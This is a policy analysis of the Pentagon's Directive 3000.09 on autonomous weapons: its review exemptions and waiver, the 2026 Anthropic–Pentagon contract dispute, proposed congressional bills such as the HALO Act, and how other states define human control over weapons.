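A working group of Pentagon officials and military staff supports the reviewers and can advise the Army on whether a weapon needs the review. Only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces can belong to the group, which excludes outside experts and victims' representatives.

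The timing of the reviews allows some work to proceed without a senior official's approval. Research and early prototypes come before formal development, and the definition of fielding excludes "testing, exercises, or experiments". Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine sent ten experimental drones against enemy soldiers. Calling such an attack an experiment would be a strained reading of the directive, because the soldiers would be real targets. The directive would be stronger if it required approval before any use against people.

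### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review. The first and largest group is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that arrive too fast or in too great a number. The third is operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and the fourth is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. The last three are exempt only when used against *materiel*, meaning equipment rather than people.

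The exemption from senior review for weapons defending uncrewed vehicles is broader than the one for crewed platforms, which covers only local defence against sudden or massed attacks. Read literally, it would let the Navy arm an uncrewed boat with a supervised gun that automatically fires on an approaching patrol boat, without senior review, even though only the patrol boat has people aboard. The gun would still have to pass its tests and a legal review. Limiting the exemption to defence against incoming missiles, rockets, shells and uncrewed aircraft would avoid this case.

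The Pentagon must document a decision that a weapon is exempt from review, but the directive doesn't specify who makes that decision or require the department to publish it. An optimistic program manager could therefore keep a weapon out of review by describing its intended use so that it fits an exemption, unless someone consulted the working group.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need" if any one of the four officials who take part in them asks. The waiver removes the two senior approvals and their checklists. The duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgement remain, so the launcher-hunting drone would still have to meet those requirements, but no senior official would have to confirm that it did.

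The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to disclose it. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver, so they at least know how many have been issued.

### Gaps in the directive

The directive covers only weapon systems, so most decision-support software falls outside it. CSIS reported that in March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, giving it a permanent place in the Pentagon's plans. As long as Maven only recommends targets, the directive doesn't require a senior review of it.

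The exclusion depends on where the software runs. The glossary lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If a drone's own software points out trucks to its operator, the Pentagon must test that software against enemy attempts to deceive it and make sure that its display is clear. The directive requires neither if a program on a server points out the same trucks to the same operator, even though she is no less likely to approve an attack on a milk tanker by mistake. Other Pentagon rules may still require these steps.

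As far as anyone outside the Pentagon knows, the military uses the most advanced AI models only in ways the directive doesn't cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. In the Iran campaign, Claude was reportedly used for decision support.

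The definitions fit even less well when software acts on its own recommendations. Just Security points to "agentic warfare", a term used by the company Scale AI for systems that plan and carry out actions in several steps. Such a system might identify the truck outside the village, pick a missile and launch it at the truck's coordinates. The missile wouldn't be semi-autonomous, because no person selected the truck, and it wouldn't be autonomous on its own, because the software selected the target. The missile and the software together would plainly be autonomous, but only if both belong to one "weapon system", a term the directive leaves to the Pentagon's general dictionary to define.

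CSIS sensibly proposes counting software that selects targets and directs weapons without an operator as an autonomous weapon system, which would close this gap. However, CSIS adds that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which is much broader. Software that only labels trucks in images can lead to a kill, though it can't engage anything. The Pentagon would do better to adopt the narrower definition and write separate testing rules for software that recommends targets.

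Deveraux, who thinks humans already decide by setting a weapon's mission and limits, objects instead that the directive is highly restrictive on development but gives little guidance on use in battle. It does require commanders to use a weapon in line with its testing, training and approval, follow the law of war, and get permission before moving it outside the exempt categories. But a colonel with an approved launcher-hunting drone wouldn't learn from the directive whether she or a general may release it, how long it may search, or what her staff must check before the mission.

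The directive requires the services to write procedures for each weapon, and the Pentagon could reasonably argue that those details belong there, since a torpedo and a drone need different instructions. But a few general limits, such as how long a weapon may search without a new decision, could apply to all weapons, and only a department-wide rule would stop each service from setting its own.

### The 2026 strategy memo and the pending update

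In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders made speed a higher priority. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force in an AI strategy memo on January 9, NOTUS reported. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memo as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. The memo also implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Liang.

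The strategy memo doesn't seem to have cancelled the directive, although such a memo can weaken a rule in practice by rewarding officials who move fast. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement, but the CRS still described the requirement as current policy in late March, and a Pentagon official cited the directive as a safeguard in June.

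The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, then gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and required a review of it every year. The update must account for rapidly changing AI and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which has goals that could conflict. The policy calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable.

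The phrase "human judgment" doesn't appear in the memorandum, so both instructions leave the drafters free to keep, define or drop the requirement for it. The memorandum does include "controllability", which means the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop could do that without approving any target beforehand.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on June 12 that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new text would guard against bad recommendations from decision-support systems, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff working on civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26 and had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

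Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he had drafted the 2023 text so that it could adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is most justified when a failure would kill American troops or waste a strike. The military has less self-interest in protecting people in a foreign village, because they can't affect anyone's career in the Pentagon.

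The deadline for the update was September 3, 2026. As of early December, no public text of an updated directive has turned up, so nobody outside the government can say whether it exists or what it requires. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without announcing it. It approved a new targeting doctrine in April without publishing it, and the presidential memorandum also called for a classified annex. Congress may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days.

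The Pentagon is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command that would use many of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which could include developing and buying its own drones. The 2023 directive requires the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. If the new command develops weapons, it should be added to that list, or each of the others may assume that somebody else is responsible for submitting them.

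### Six questions for comparing policies

Six questions make it possible to compare the directive with laws, contracts and other countries' policies: who makes the decision to attack, what one approval covers, which exceptions apply, what legal force the rule has, what the government publishes and who checks compliance. A policy scores *strong* on a question if its answer is definite and would support the two commitments, *partial* if its answer only partly meets that standard, and *weak* if it leaves the matter open or lets the people it binds decide.

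| Question | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise judgement, but no rule makes a person choose each target | Partial |
| Unit of approval | The use of a weapon system, with no maximum area, duration or number of attacks | Weak |
| Exceptions | A written list of exemptions from senior review, plus a waiver for undefined "urgent military need" | Partial |
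| Legal force | An order that binds the whole department, which the department can rewrite | Partial |
| What is published | The rule itself, but not the reviews, approvals or waivers | Partial |
| Who checks? | Officials inside the department | Weak |

The score for publication is generous. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The public doesn't know how many weapons the reviewers have approved or rejected, so it can't judge whether the review is as restrictive as Deveraux thinks. The score for legal force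 reflects how easily a president can reopen the text, as one did in NSPM-11.

The internal checks could also weaken. Liang reported a proposed two-thirds budget cut for the Pentagon's operational testing office, which evaluates whether some of these weapons meet their testing standards. Reports to Congress offer some outside scrutiny, but they are required by separate laws, not by the directive.

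The directive could most easily raise its score on the unit of approval. It already requires weapons to stay within the time and area that a commander intends, so the update could require commanders to write down all four limits of bounded approval before each mission, and could cap how far commanders may extend those limits.

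## Making the requirement binding in US law and supplier contracts

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 by itself, so people who want a firmer rule have looked for one it can't change alone. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to hold the department to limits in a contract, and members of Congress proposed at least seven versions of a law.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

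Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to accept "any lawful use". When Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed both limits, the Pentagon took what Liang called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage American systems.

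Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about weapons than about who should set the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves, but he didn't rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to use AI that way, and that the law, not a company, should limit the armed forces.

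The Pentagon's argument has some force. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and troops would be in danger if a supplier could withdraw a tool during a battle. But "any lawful use" offers little protection here, because neither US statutes nor the directive required a person to approve each target.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation. The cases were about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and neither ruling settled whether a human must approve an attack.

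OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but a clause the company published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive lets some weapons choose their own targets, the clause may forbid very little today. If Congress passed a stricter law, the clause would become stricter without renegotiation.

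### What a supplier's limit can secure

A supplier's limit covers only the use it describes. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Claude played a part in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January and in the first day of the Iran campaign. A ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent such uses, as long as people choose the targets.

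A supplier may also have no way to detect a breach. If the military runs a model on a classified network, the company may never learn that someone has connected its output to a drone launcher. If the company did find out, it could do little more than end the contract or sue. The family of a person killed in a resulting attack isn't a party to the contract, so they would have great difficulty enforcing it.

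The Pentagon can also switch suppliers, and the government is making that easier. A May subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* set the goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Basumallik and colleagues note that President Trump's June memorandum ordered a review of purchasing rules so that the department could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. There are good military reasons not to depend on one company, but a supplier that the Pentagon can replace in a month has little bargaining power. For some tasks, the department could use a model that anyone can download, with no supplier to object.

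Suppliers have more influence over what they build than over what a customer does with a finished product. Anthropic can decline to adapt Claude for steering weapons, and it can tell the Pentagon where the model fails. Its refusal also turned a technical policy into a public controversy in which the directive featured prominently. The controversy may have been the refusal's largest effect, because several of the bills that followed would apply to every supplier.

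### What Congress had already enacted

Before 2026 Congress had not told the Pentagon who must decide to attack, but it had required the department to report on its own rule. Basumallik and colleagues describe three provisions in successive defence acts:

- **Fiscal 2024:** The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, and explain the change.
- **Fiscal 2025:** It must report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver.
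- **Fiscal 2026:** It must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice has to describe the weapon, give the reason and estimate how long the waiver will last.

The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. The law doesn't require the department to publish the notice, which can also come weeks after the waiver. If the deputy secretary waived the reviews for a launcher-hunting drone on March 1, the committees might not learn of it until March 31, after four weeks of attacks.

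The committees can also lose track of a waiver that lasts longer than expected. Suppose the notice gave an expected duration of six months and the drone was still in use two years later. The law wouldn't require a second notice, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that an old waiver might not show up in the yearly reports either. They suggest that Congress require an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end, and regular updates on any waiver that has no expected end.

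The fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI models under a standard framework by January 2028. A model counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool used by a few small teams could fall below that threshold while handling hundreds of targets a day.

These laws help Congress ask informed questions, but the Pentagon could comply with all of them and still field weapons that select their own targets. To require a human decision, Congress would have to regulate the attack itself.

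### The HALO bill, clause by clause

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the HALO Act, S. 4697, on June 8, 2026. It would turn much of the directive into law and add several requirements.

For each engagement or "class of engagements", the Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander, however much AI contributed to the attack. This officer "shall exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". An inspector could easily check whether the record names a commander, but establishing that the officer exercised "ultimate" judgement is as hard as establishing that a level of judgement was "appropriate".

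The U.S. Senate text of the bill also makes an awkward choice by defining the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a four-star general at a distant headquarters rather than the major who studied the truck outside the village. With 500 targets a day, the general would have to delay most attacks or approve them without careful review. It would be better to record which officer approved each attack and hold the general responsible for the limits that officer worked under.

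The bill's limits on time, place and target come close to bounded approval, but they don't include a maximum number of attacks. The bill also says that a weapon may not expand its own limits "without explicit human authorization". This is a clear rule, since the software's records would show whether a weapon had broken it.

A neighbouring clause contains a drafting mistake. It lists the steps a weapon may take only after the commander reviews them, and one of them is "taking actions contravening applicable law". A reader could conclude that a commander may approve an unlawful attack. That reading would probably fail because the bill bans unlawful uses of AI elsewhere, but the drafters should remove the words.

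The bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of target-selection data, the software's "decision logic" and the operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. In the case of the milk tanker, these records might show the 40-second gap in tracking that the crew never saw. The bill doesn't specify how long the Pentagon must keep the records or give an outside auditor access to them.

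The publication clause is the weakest part of the bill for anyone who wants armed forces to publish their protocols. It requires the Pentagon to publish only its 2020 ethical principles for AI and its 2022 strategy for carrying them out. Neither covers what a crew should do when a truck drives under trees. The clause does, usefully, require the department to publish any revision at least 30 days before it takes effect. The same requirement for Directive 3000.09 would have prevented the uncertainty over whether an updated version exists.

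Under the bill, an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link could engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. It could therefore choose its own targets, within its limits, only while someone can monitor it. This is sensible, though it removes autonomy in the situation where armies want it most.

The wording leaves two gaps. First, the ban extends to "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. Schiff may have added these words to broaden the ban, but they imply that an operator *could* select a class in advance. A drone sent after "mobile launchers" might then keep hunting for them after its link failed. Second, the clause applies only "in the event of degraded or lost communications". The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so the clause might not cover it. A better rule would cover any weapon that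 can't reach an operator, for whatever reason.

**Defensive exceptions.** The bill exempts systems used only against incoming missiles, rockets, shells and similar munitions if there is too little time to authorize each interception and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously injured. These conditions are narrower than the directive's. But the second item on the exempt list is "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defence against drones, but as written, the bill exempts the drones themselves. The bill would also require senior review of defensive weapons outside this exception if they covered a densely populated area, which the directive doesn't require.

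Under the bill, testing "may include" checks that operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Making these checks optional is odd, given that the bill requires cyber tests every three months.

### "Identify, select, or engage"

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Schiff's bill changes "select and engage" to "identify, select, or engage", so any one of the three is enough.

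If a pilot fires a missile with AI image recognition at an aircraft she has chosen, the missile is semi-autonomous under the bill because she picked the target. It is also autonomous because it engages the target without further help. The bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they can't function as autonomous ones, so this missile would need two senior reviews, as would many other homing weapons that use AI. The officials who conduct these reviews would have less time for the weapons that most need their attention, such as a drone that searches a valley by itself.

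The word "identify" broadens the definition further. An armed drone that recognises trucks would count as autonomous even if it waits for an operator to choose one and fire. Schiff seems to have noticed the problem, because a later section exempts systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets. That exemption doesn't cover the armed drone, which can also fire on the targets it identifies.

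Software that only labels trucks for an officer qualifies for the bill's record-keeping exemption. It would still have to pass the bill's tests, but the Pentagon wouldn't have to keep the records that could explain a wrong label. The exemption doesn't cover software that also ranks targets. The bill expressly applies to AI that recommends targets, but only within a weapon system, a term it doesn't define, and it excludes systems that aren't weapons. The bill could therefore cover or exclude Maven's recommendations.

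The new wording covers weapons that a human already aims and may leave out software that influences the human's choice. It would be simpler to keep "select and engage" for autonomous weapons and set separate duties for any software that recommends targets, wherever it runs.

### The other proposals

The Senate committee's text began as a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's defence act. Much of it repeats the directive, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang says the text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. In it, the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

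The draft adds some requirements that an inspector could check. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, the weapon must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and the Pentagon must keep records of how targets were selected. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, rules on testing and human oversight would apply before prototyping, which is earlier than the directive's first senior review. The draft doesn't address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the reviews.

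The committee also adopted a provision from Senator Mark Kelly and substantial parts of a bill that he wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's amendment would write the 2023 directive into law, but that directive already allows a weapon to attack without anyone approving the target. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstate what the amendment could do when they report that it would block the removal of humans from the kill chain and so effectively override the president's order to revise the directive.

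The nuclear clause in the committee's text is much firmer. It prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Schiff's bill would also forbid removing a human from actions critical to informing the president's decisions, much as Markey's 2024 amendment proposed. However, an officer who merely passed on a false alarm from warning software would satisfy that wording. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

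**The incident repository** would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Schiff proposed a similar repository, and the House proposed a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

**The House provision** would give the Pentagon a year to update its policies. The May draft covers AI that supports or "materially" influences decisions on force, including software that develops targets or matches weapons to them. The policy would therefore cover Maven, which the directive mostly does not. But the draft lets the department decide nearly all of the policy's content. It calls for "appropriate and operationally responsive" approval requirements and "realistic and combat-effective" ways for operators to intervene, and the department could interpret those phrases almost any way it wanted.

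A later House version was more specific. It included a requirement, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, to "preserve existing human command responsibility", with procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force. That would help investigators find the responsible officer, but it doesn't limit how many attacks an officer may authorize at once. The May draft also required reports to Congress twice a year through 2032 on which systems the Pentagon had approved, restricted or suspended.

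**Gillibrand's bill**, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would regulate the decision to put a system into use. It lists "high-consequence" applications, including autonomous weapons and AI that recommends targets for lethal attacks. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone more senior would have to approve each application in writing, after tests and a legal review. Congress would receive notice 15 days before the first use of a new category, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

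Her definition of deployment closes a gap in the directive, which doesn't count experiments as fielding. Under the bill, an experiment is exempt from approval only if it takes place in a controlled environment, so sending ten trial drones against enemy soldiers would clearly need a signature. But the bill requires notice by category, so once the Pentagon has reported one kind of autonomous drone, it could argue that the next model belongs to the same category and needs no new notice.

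Two shorter proposals come closest to the commitment in plain language. Senator Elissa Slotkin would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, and Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs want humans to make the final decision whenever the military uses lethal force. The effect of both depends on how much a single approval can cover. If one authorization could cover a month of attacks on any tank, commanders would rarely break the rule.

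| Proposal | Decision it regulates | Plain facts that would show a breach | Bright line or standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act | Control of force by a named commander, within limits | No name, no records, or a weapon that widened its own limits | Some bright lines around a standard |
| Senate committee text, with Kelly's provision | "Appropriate" judgement by commanders and operators | No records, or no means of stopping the weapon | Mostly the existing standard |
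| Senate nuclear clause | Nuclear launch | AI made the launch decision | Bright line |
| House provision | The Pentagon's choice of policy | A missed deadline or report | Standard, with the content left to the Pentagon |
| Gillibrand's bill | Putting an AI application into use | No signed approval or notice to Congress | Bright line for deployment, not for each attack |
| Slotkin's bill | Firing an autonomous weapon to kill | No human authorization | Bright line, as strict as its definition of authorization |
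| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs' bill | Use of lethal force | No final human decision | Bright line only if it defines "final decision" |

None of these proposals combines a human decision on each target, or on a tightly limited group of attacks, with publication of the rules that crews follow. A stronger bill could take Slotkin's ban, attach Schiff's limits and records to every authorization, add a maximum number of attacks, and extend the duties on testing and records to the recommendation software in the House draft.

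### The compromise defence act of December 2026

Most of these ideas could become law only through the yearly defence act, which Congress almost always passes. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers in October to use the act for that purpose.

On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text for fiscal 2027. Negotiators based it on the bill the committee reported on June 16 and the one the House passed on July 22. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed the same day, still had no bill number. Before it could become law, both chambers had to pass it and send it to the president.

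The first two titles of the compromise deal with procurement, research and testing. They include sections on autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and a plan for formations built around drones. None of their headings mentions a general rule on human judgement. This is weak evidence that negotiators dropped such a rule, because the House had put its provision in Title XV, among cyberspace matters. Whether the Senate's rules, the nuclear clause and the incident repository survived depends on the later titles. The committee's June draft is a poor guide to those titles, since negotiators often soften or remove contested provisions.

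### Enforcement

A statute needs a consequence that doesn't depend on the department it restrains. The HALO Act has the toughest consequence of these proposals. The act would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the secretary of defence would have another 180 days to review every covered weapon already in use. If he couldn't attest that a weapon complied, he would have to "immediately cease all use" of it.

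Two other clauses in the bill undermine this order. One requires the secretary to send Congress a plan for each non-compliant weapon, including any justification for "continued use" while the Pentagon fixes it. The other requires the justification for keeping such weapons in the field twice a year. A secretary could argue that these clauses let him keep using a weapon as long as he explains why. If Congress wants an emergency exception, it should write one with a time limit.

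The secretary would also be judging his own department. Both Schiff's bill and the Senate committee's text give important testing duties to the Pentagon's operational testing office, which may lose most of its budget. Without enough money to run the tests, the office couldn't supply evidence of a breach.

Courts are unlikely to enforce the requirement, because judges are reluctant to review military operations and relatives of people killed abroad seldom get a hearing. Congress could enforce it more effectively by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on any autonomous attack that lacks a recorded approval. An official who knowingly violated the ban could face penalties under the Antideficiency Act, which governs federal spending.

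A president might still ignore the ban by claiming that Congress can't direct operations in wartime. Kelly voted against the defence bill that contained his provision, partly because Trump had defied Congress by going to war with Iran. No wording can force a president to obey, but a clear rule would at least make disobedience obvious.

### Sunset clauses and the charge of rigidity

The main objection to legislating is that AI changes faster than Congress can update the law. A definition that fits today's drones may fit the next generation badly, and troops could be stuck with it during a war. To reduce this risk, Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress might preserve the Pentagon's ability to waive parts of the policy, or add a *sunset clause*, which would make the law expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed it.

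A sunset clause would force lawmakers to look at the evidence again, but it would also end the requirement if they couldn't agree to renew it. Either chamber could let the law expire by doing nothing, whereas repealing an ordinary statute requires both chambers to vote for repeal. A one-year limit would be especially poor for the HALO Act, because the secretary's first review of existing weapons could finish 360 days after enactment, leaving Congress five days to study the results.

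Congress could get most of the benefit of a sunset clause by requiring a yearly review while leaving the rule in force until it passed a new one. It could hold the review when it takes up the annual defence act. If the law could not pass without a sunset clause, two years would be safer than one, and Congress could let only the technical provisions expire.

Those technical provisions are the most open to criticism as too rigid. The HALO Act requires weapons to follow the 2020 principles and the 2022 strategy as they stood on January 1, 2025. This stops the Pentagon from weakening the law by rewriting the documents, but it makes the law depend on guidance that predates most of today's AI. The bill also copies the directive's instructions on the state transition matrix, but testing methods like this belong in a directive, which engineers can update.

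The objection is much weaker against a rule that a named person must approve an attack, because better software doesn't make that rule obsolete. It might make the rule more burdensome, if weapons became so accurate that reviewers hardly ever caught a mistake. Congress could allow for this by letting the secretary suspend the rule in writing for one kind of weapon, for at most 90 days. The secretary would have to notify Congress within 48 hours, and Congress would have to vote before any extension. The Pentagon could then respond to an emergency within a day, but a permanent change would need Congress's consent.

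## How other states and international talks treat human control

Nearly every government that has taken a position says humans must stay in control of weapons. Few say how much one human decision may cover, and none of the national policies compared here clearly requires a person to approve each target.

### Britain, France and the Netherlands

The British Ministry of Defence's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The policy therefore permits bounded approval, such as an officer sending a drone to search one valley for missile launchers between 2 and 4 a.m. But it sets no maximum area or duration, and "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate" in the US directive.

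In November 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a set of internal rules for all its AI. Each main part of the department must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess and manage ethical risks for as long as a system is in use. JSP 936 is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers software that recommends targets as well as weapons. The ministry also published the first part of JSP 936, the directive itself, which partly meets the second commitment. But the rules are mostly for people who buy and build systems, and they don't cover whether a crew should ask for a new approval after its sensors lose a truck under trees.

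In France's best-known statement, defence minister Florence Parly said in April 2019 that France refused to entrust "the decision of life or death" to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control. Two years later, the ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, interpreted this refusal narrowly. It rejected lethal weapons that could change their own rules of engagement and attack without any assessment by commanders, but accepted, with conditions, weapons that have some autonomy within a framework that commanders set.

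In 2022 France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European states proposed to the UN talks that some autonomous weapons be banned and the rest regulated. The ban would apply to weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The word "completely" makes this ban very narrow. It would not cover a drone that a colonel switches on for a month, because the colonel is still responsible for it. For all other autonomous weapons, the seven states wanted commanders to define the mission, the types of target and the limits in time and space, but they did not propose a maximum number of attacks.

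The Dutch government had been more explicit about where the human decision falls. In a 2017 paper for the talks, it defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, "following a human decision to deploy the weapon", and whose attack nobody can stop after launch. It argued that humans can still have meaningful control in a "wider loop", where they choose the targets and the weapon and estimate civilian harm during planning. This amounts to bounded approval if the planning is detailed, but it is hard to distinguish from deployment approval if planners only specify "tanks".

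### China, Russia and Israel

In 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, work without human control for their entire mission, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and teach themselves new abilities beyond what humans expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, the ban wouldn't cover a drone that hunted people for a week, as long as it could be turned off.

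The same Chinese paper called a weapon acceptable if humans could suspend it "at any time", among other conditions. Taken literally, this condition is stricter than American policy, because nobody can suspend a heat-seeking missile in flight or a drone whose link the enemy has jammed. Many existing weapons therefore fall into neither of China's categories. The only prior human decision the paper supports is approval of deployment. It calls for a person on the loop, who can stop a weapon but hasn't necessarily chosen what it attacks.

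At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that human control was important for obeying the law of war, but that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. The quotation comes from the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons might reduce harm. Under this policy, a state could count approving a weapon's deployment as human control, so nobody could show that Russia had broken it. Using the drone without an antenna that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would be consistent with the policy if an officer had ordered the launch.

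Israel told the talks in 2018 that "humans are always those who decide" and that autonomous weapons are what they decide upon. This statement is meant to describe every autonomous weapon, so it can't rule any out. It resembles Deveraux's claim that humans are always in control, and it supports treating a human's approval of deployment as sufficient control. Israel's practice may be stricter than its position at the talks, since its military says analysts must examine each target independently.

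### Austria and the states that want a treaty

Austria has led the campaign for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding agreement to ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions" of these weapons. The critical functions are selecting and attacking targets. The proposal didn't specify whether control over selection meant target approval or tight limits on area and time.

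At the September 2026 meeting, the Austrian delegate said that humans "must always remain in control" of autonomous weapons and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". The table shows how much national approaches already differ, using the same six questions as the assessment of Directive 3000.09.

| State | Who decides | Unit of approval | Exceptions | Legal force | What is published | Who checks |
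|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commanders and operators, using "appropriate" judgement | Use of a weapon system, with no maximum area, time or number of attacks | Listed exemptions from senior review, and a waiver | Order of the department | The directive, but not approvals or waivers | Pentagon officials, with some reports to Congress |
| United Kingdom | Humans, to a "context-appropriate" degree | Not fixed; may be an attack within preset limits | None listed, because the standard is flexible | Ministry policy and internal rules | The 2022 policy and the first part of JSP 936 | Ministry officials |
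| France | Military command | A mission with set target types, time and area | The refusal covers only full autonomy | Ministry policy | Speeches, the ethics opinion and papers for the UN talks | The ministry, with advice from its ethics committee |
| Netherlands | Humans in the "wider loop" | Deployment against preset criteria, after planning | None listed | Government policy | Papers for the UN talks and letters to parliament | The ministry, answerable to parliament |
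| China | A human able to suspend the weapon | Use of a weapon system | Anything short of the five "unacceptable" features may escape the ban | Diplomatic position | Papers for the UN talks | No outside body |
| Russia | Humans, in a form the state chooses | Whatever the state chooses | No fixed rule to make exceptions to | Diplomatic position | Statements and papers for the UN talks | No outside body |
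| Israel | The human who decides to use the weapon | Use of a weapon system | None listed | Diplomatic position | Statements at the UN talks | The military's own procedures |
| Austria | Humans with "meaningful" control | Not fixed, but must cover selecting and attacking | To be negotiated in a treaty | Diplomatic position | Statements and treaty proposals | To be negotiated in a treaty |

Austria has never had to apply its position in a large war, which is partly why its row looks demanding. The American row looks permissive partly because the Pentagon's written rules are detailed enough for outsiders to find the gaps.

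### Shared declarations

The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 is the broadest set of voluntary rules for military AI, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision to attack. Under it, governments should review weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, test systems, train staff to recognise automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each government decides which uses count as high-consequence.

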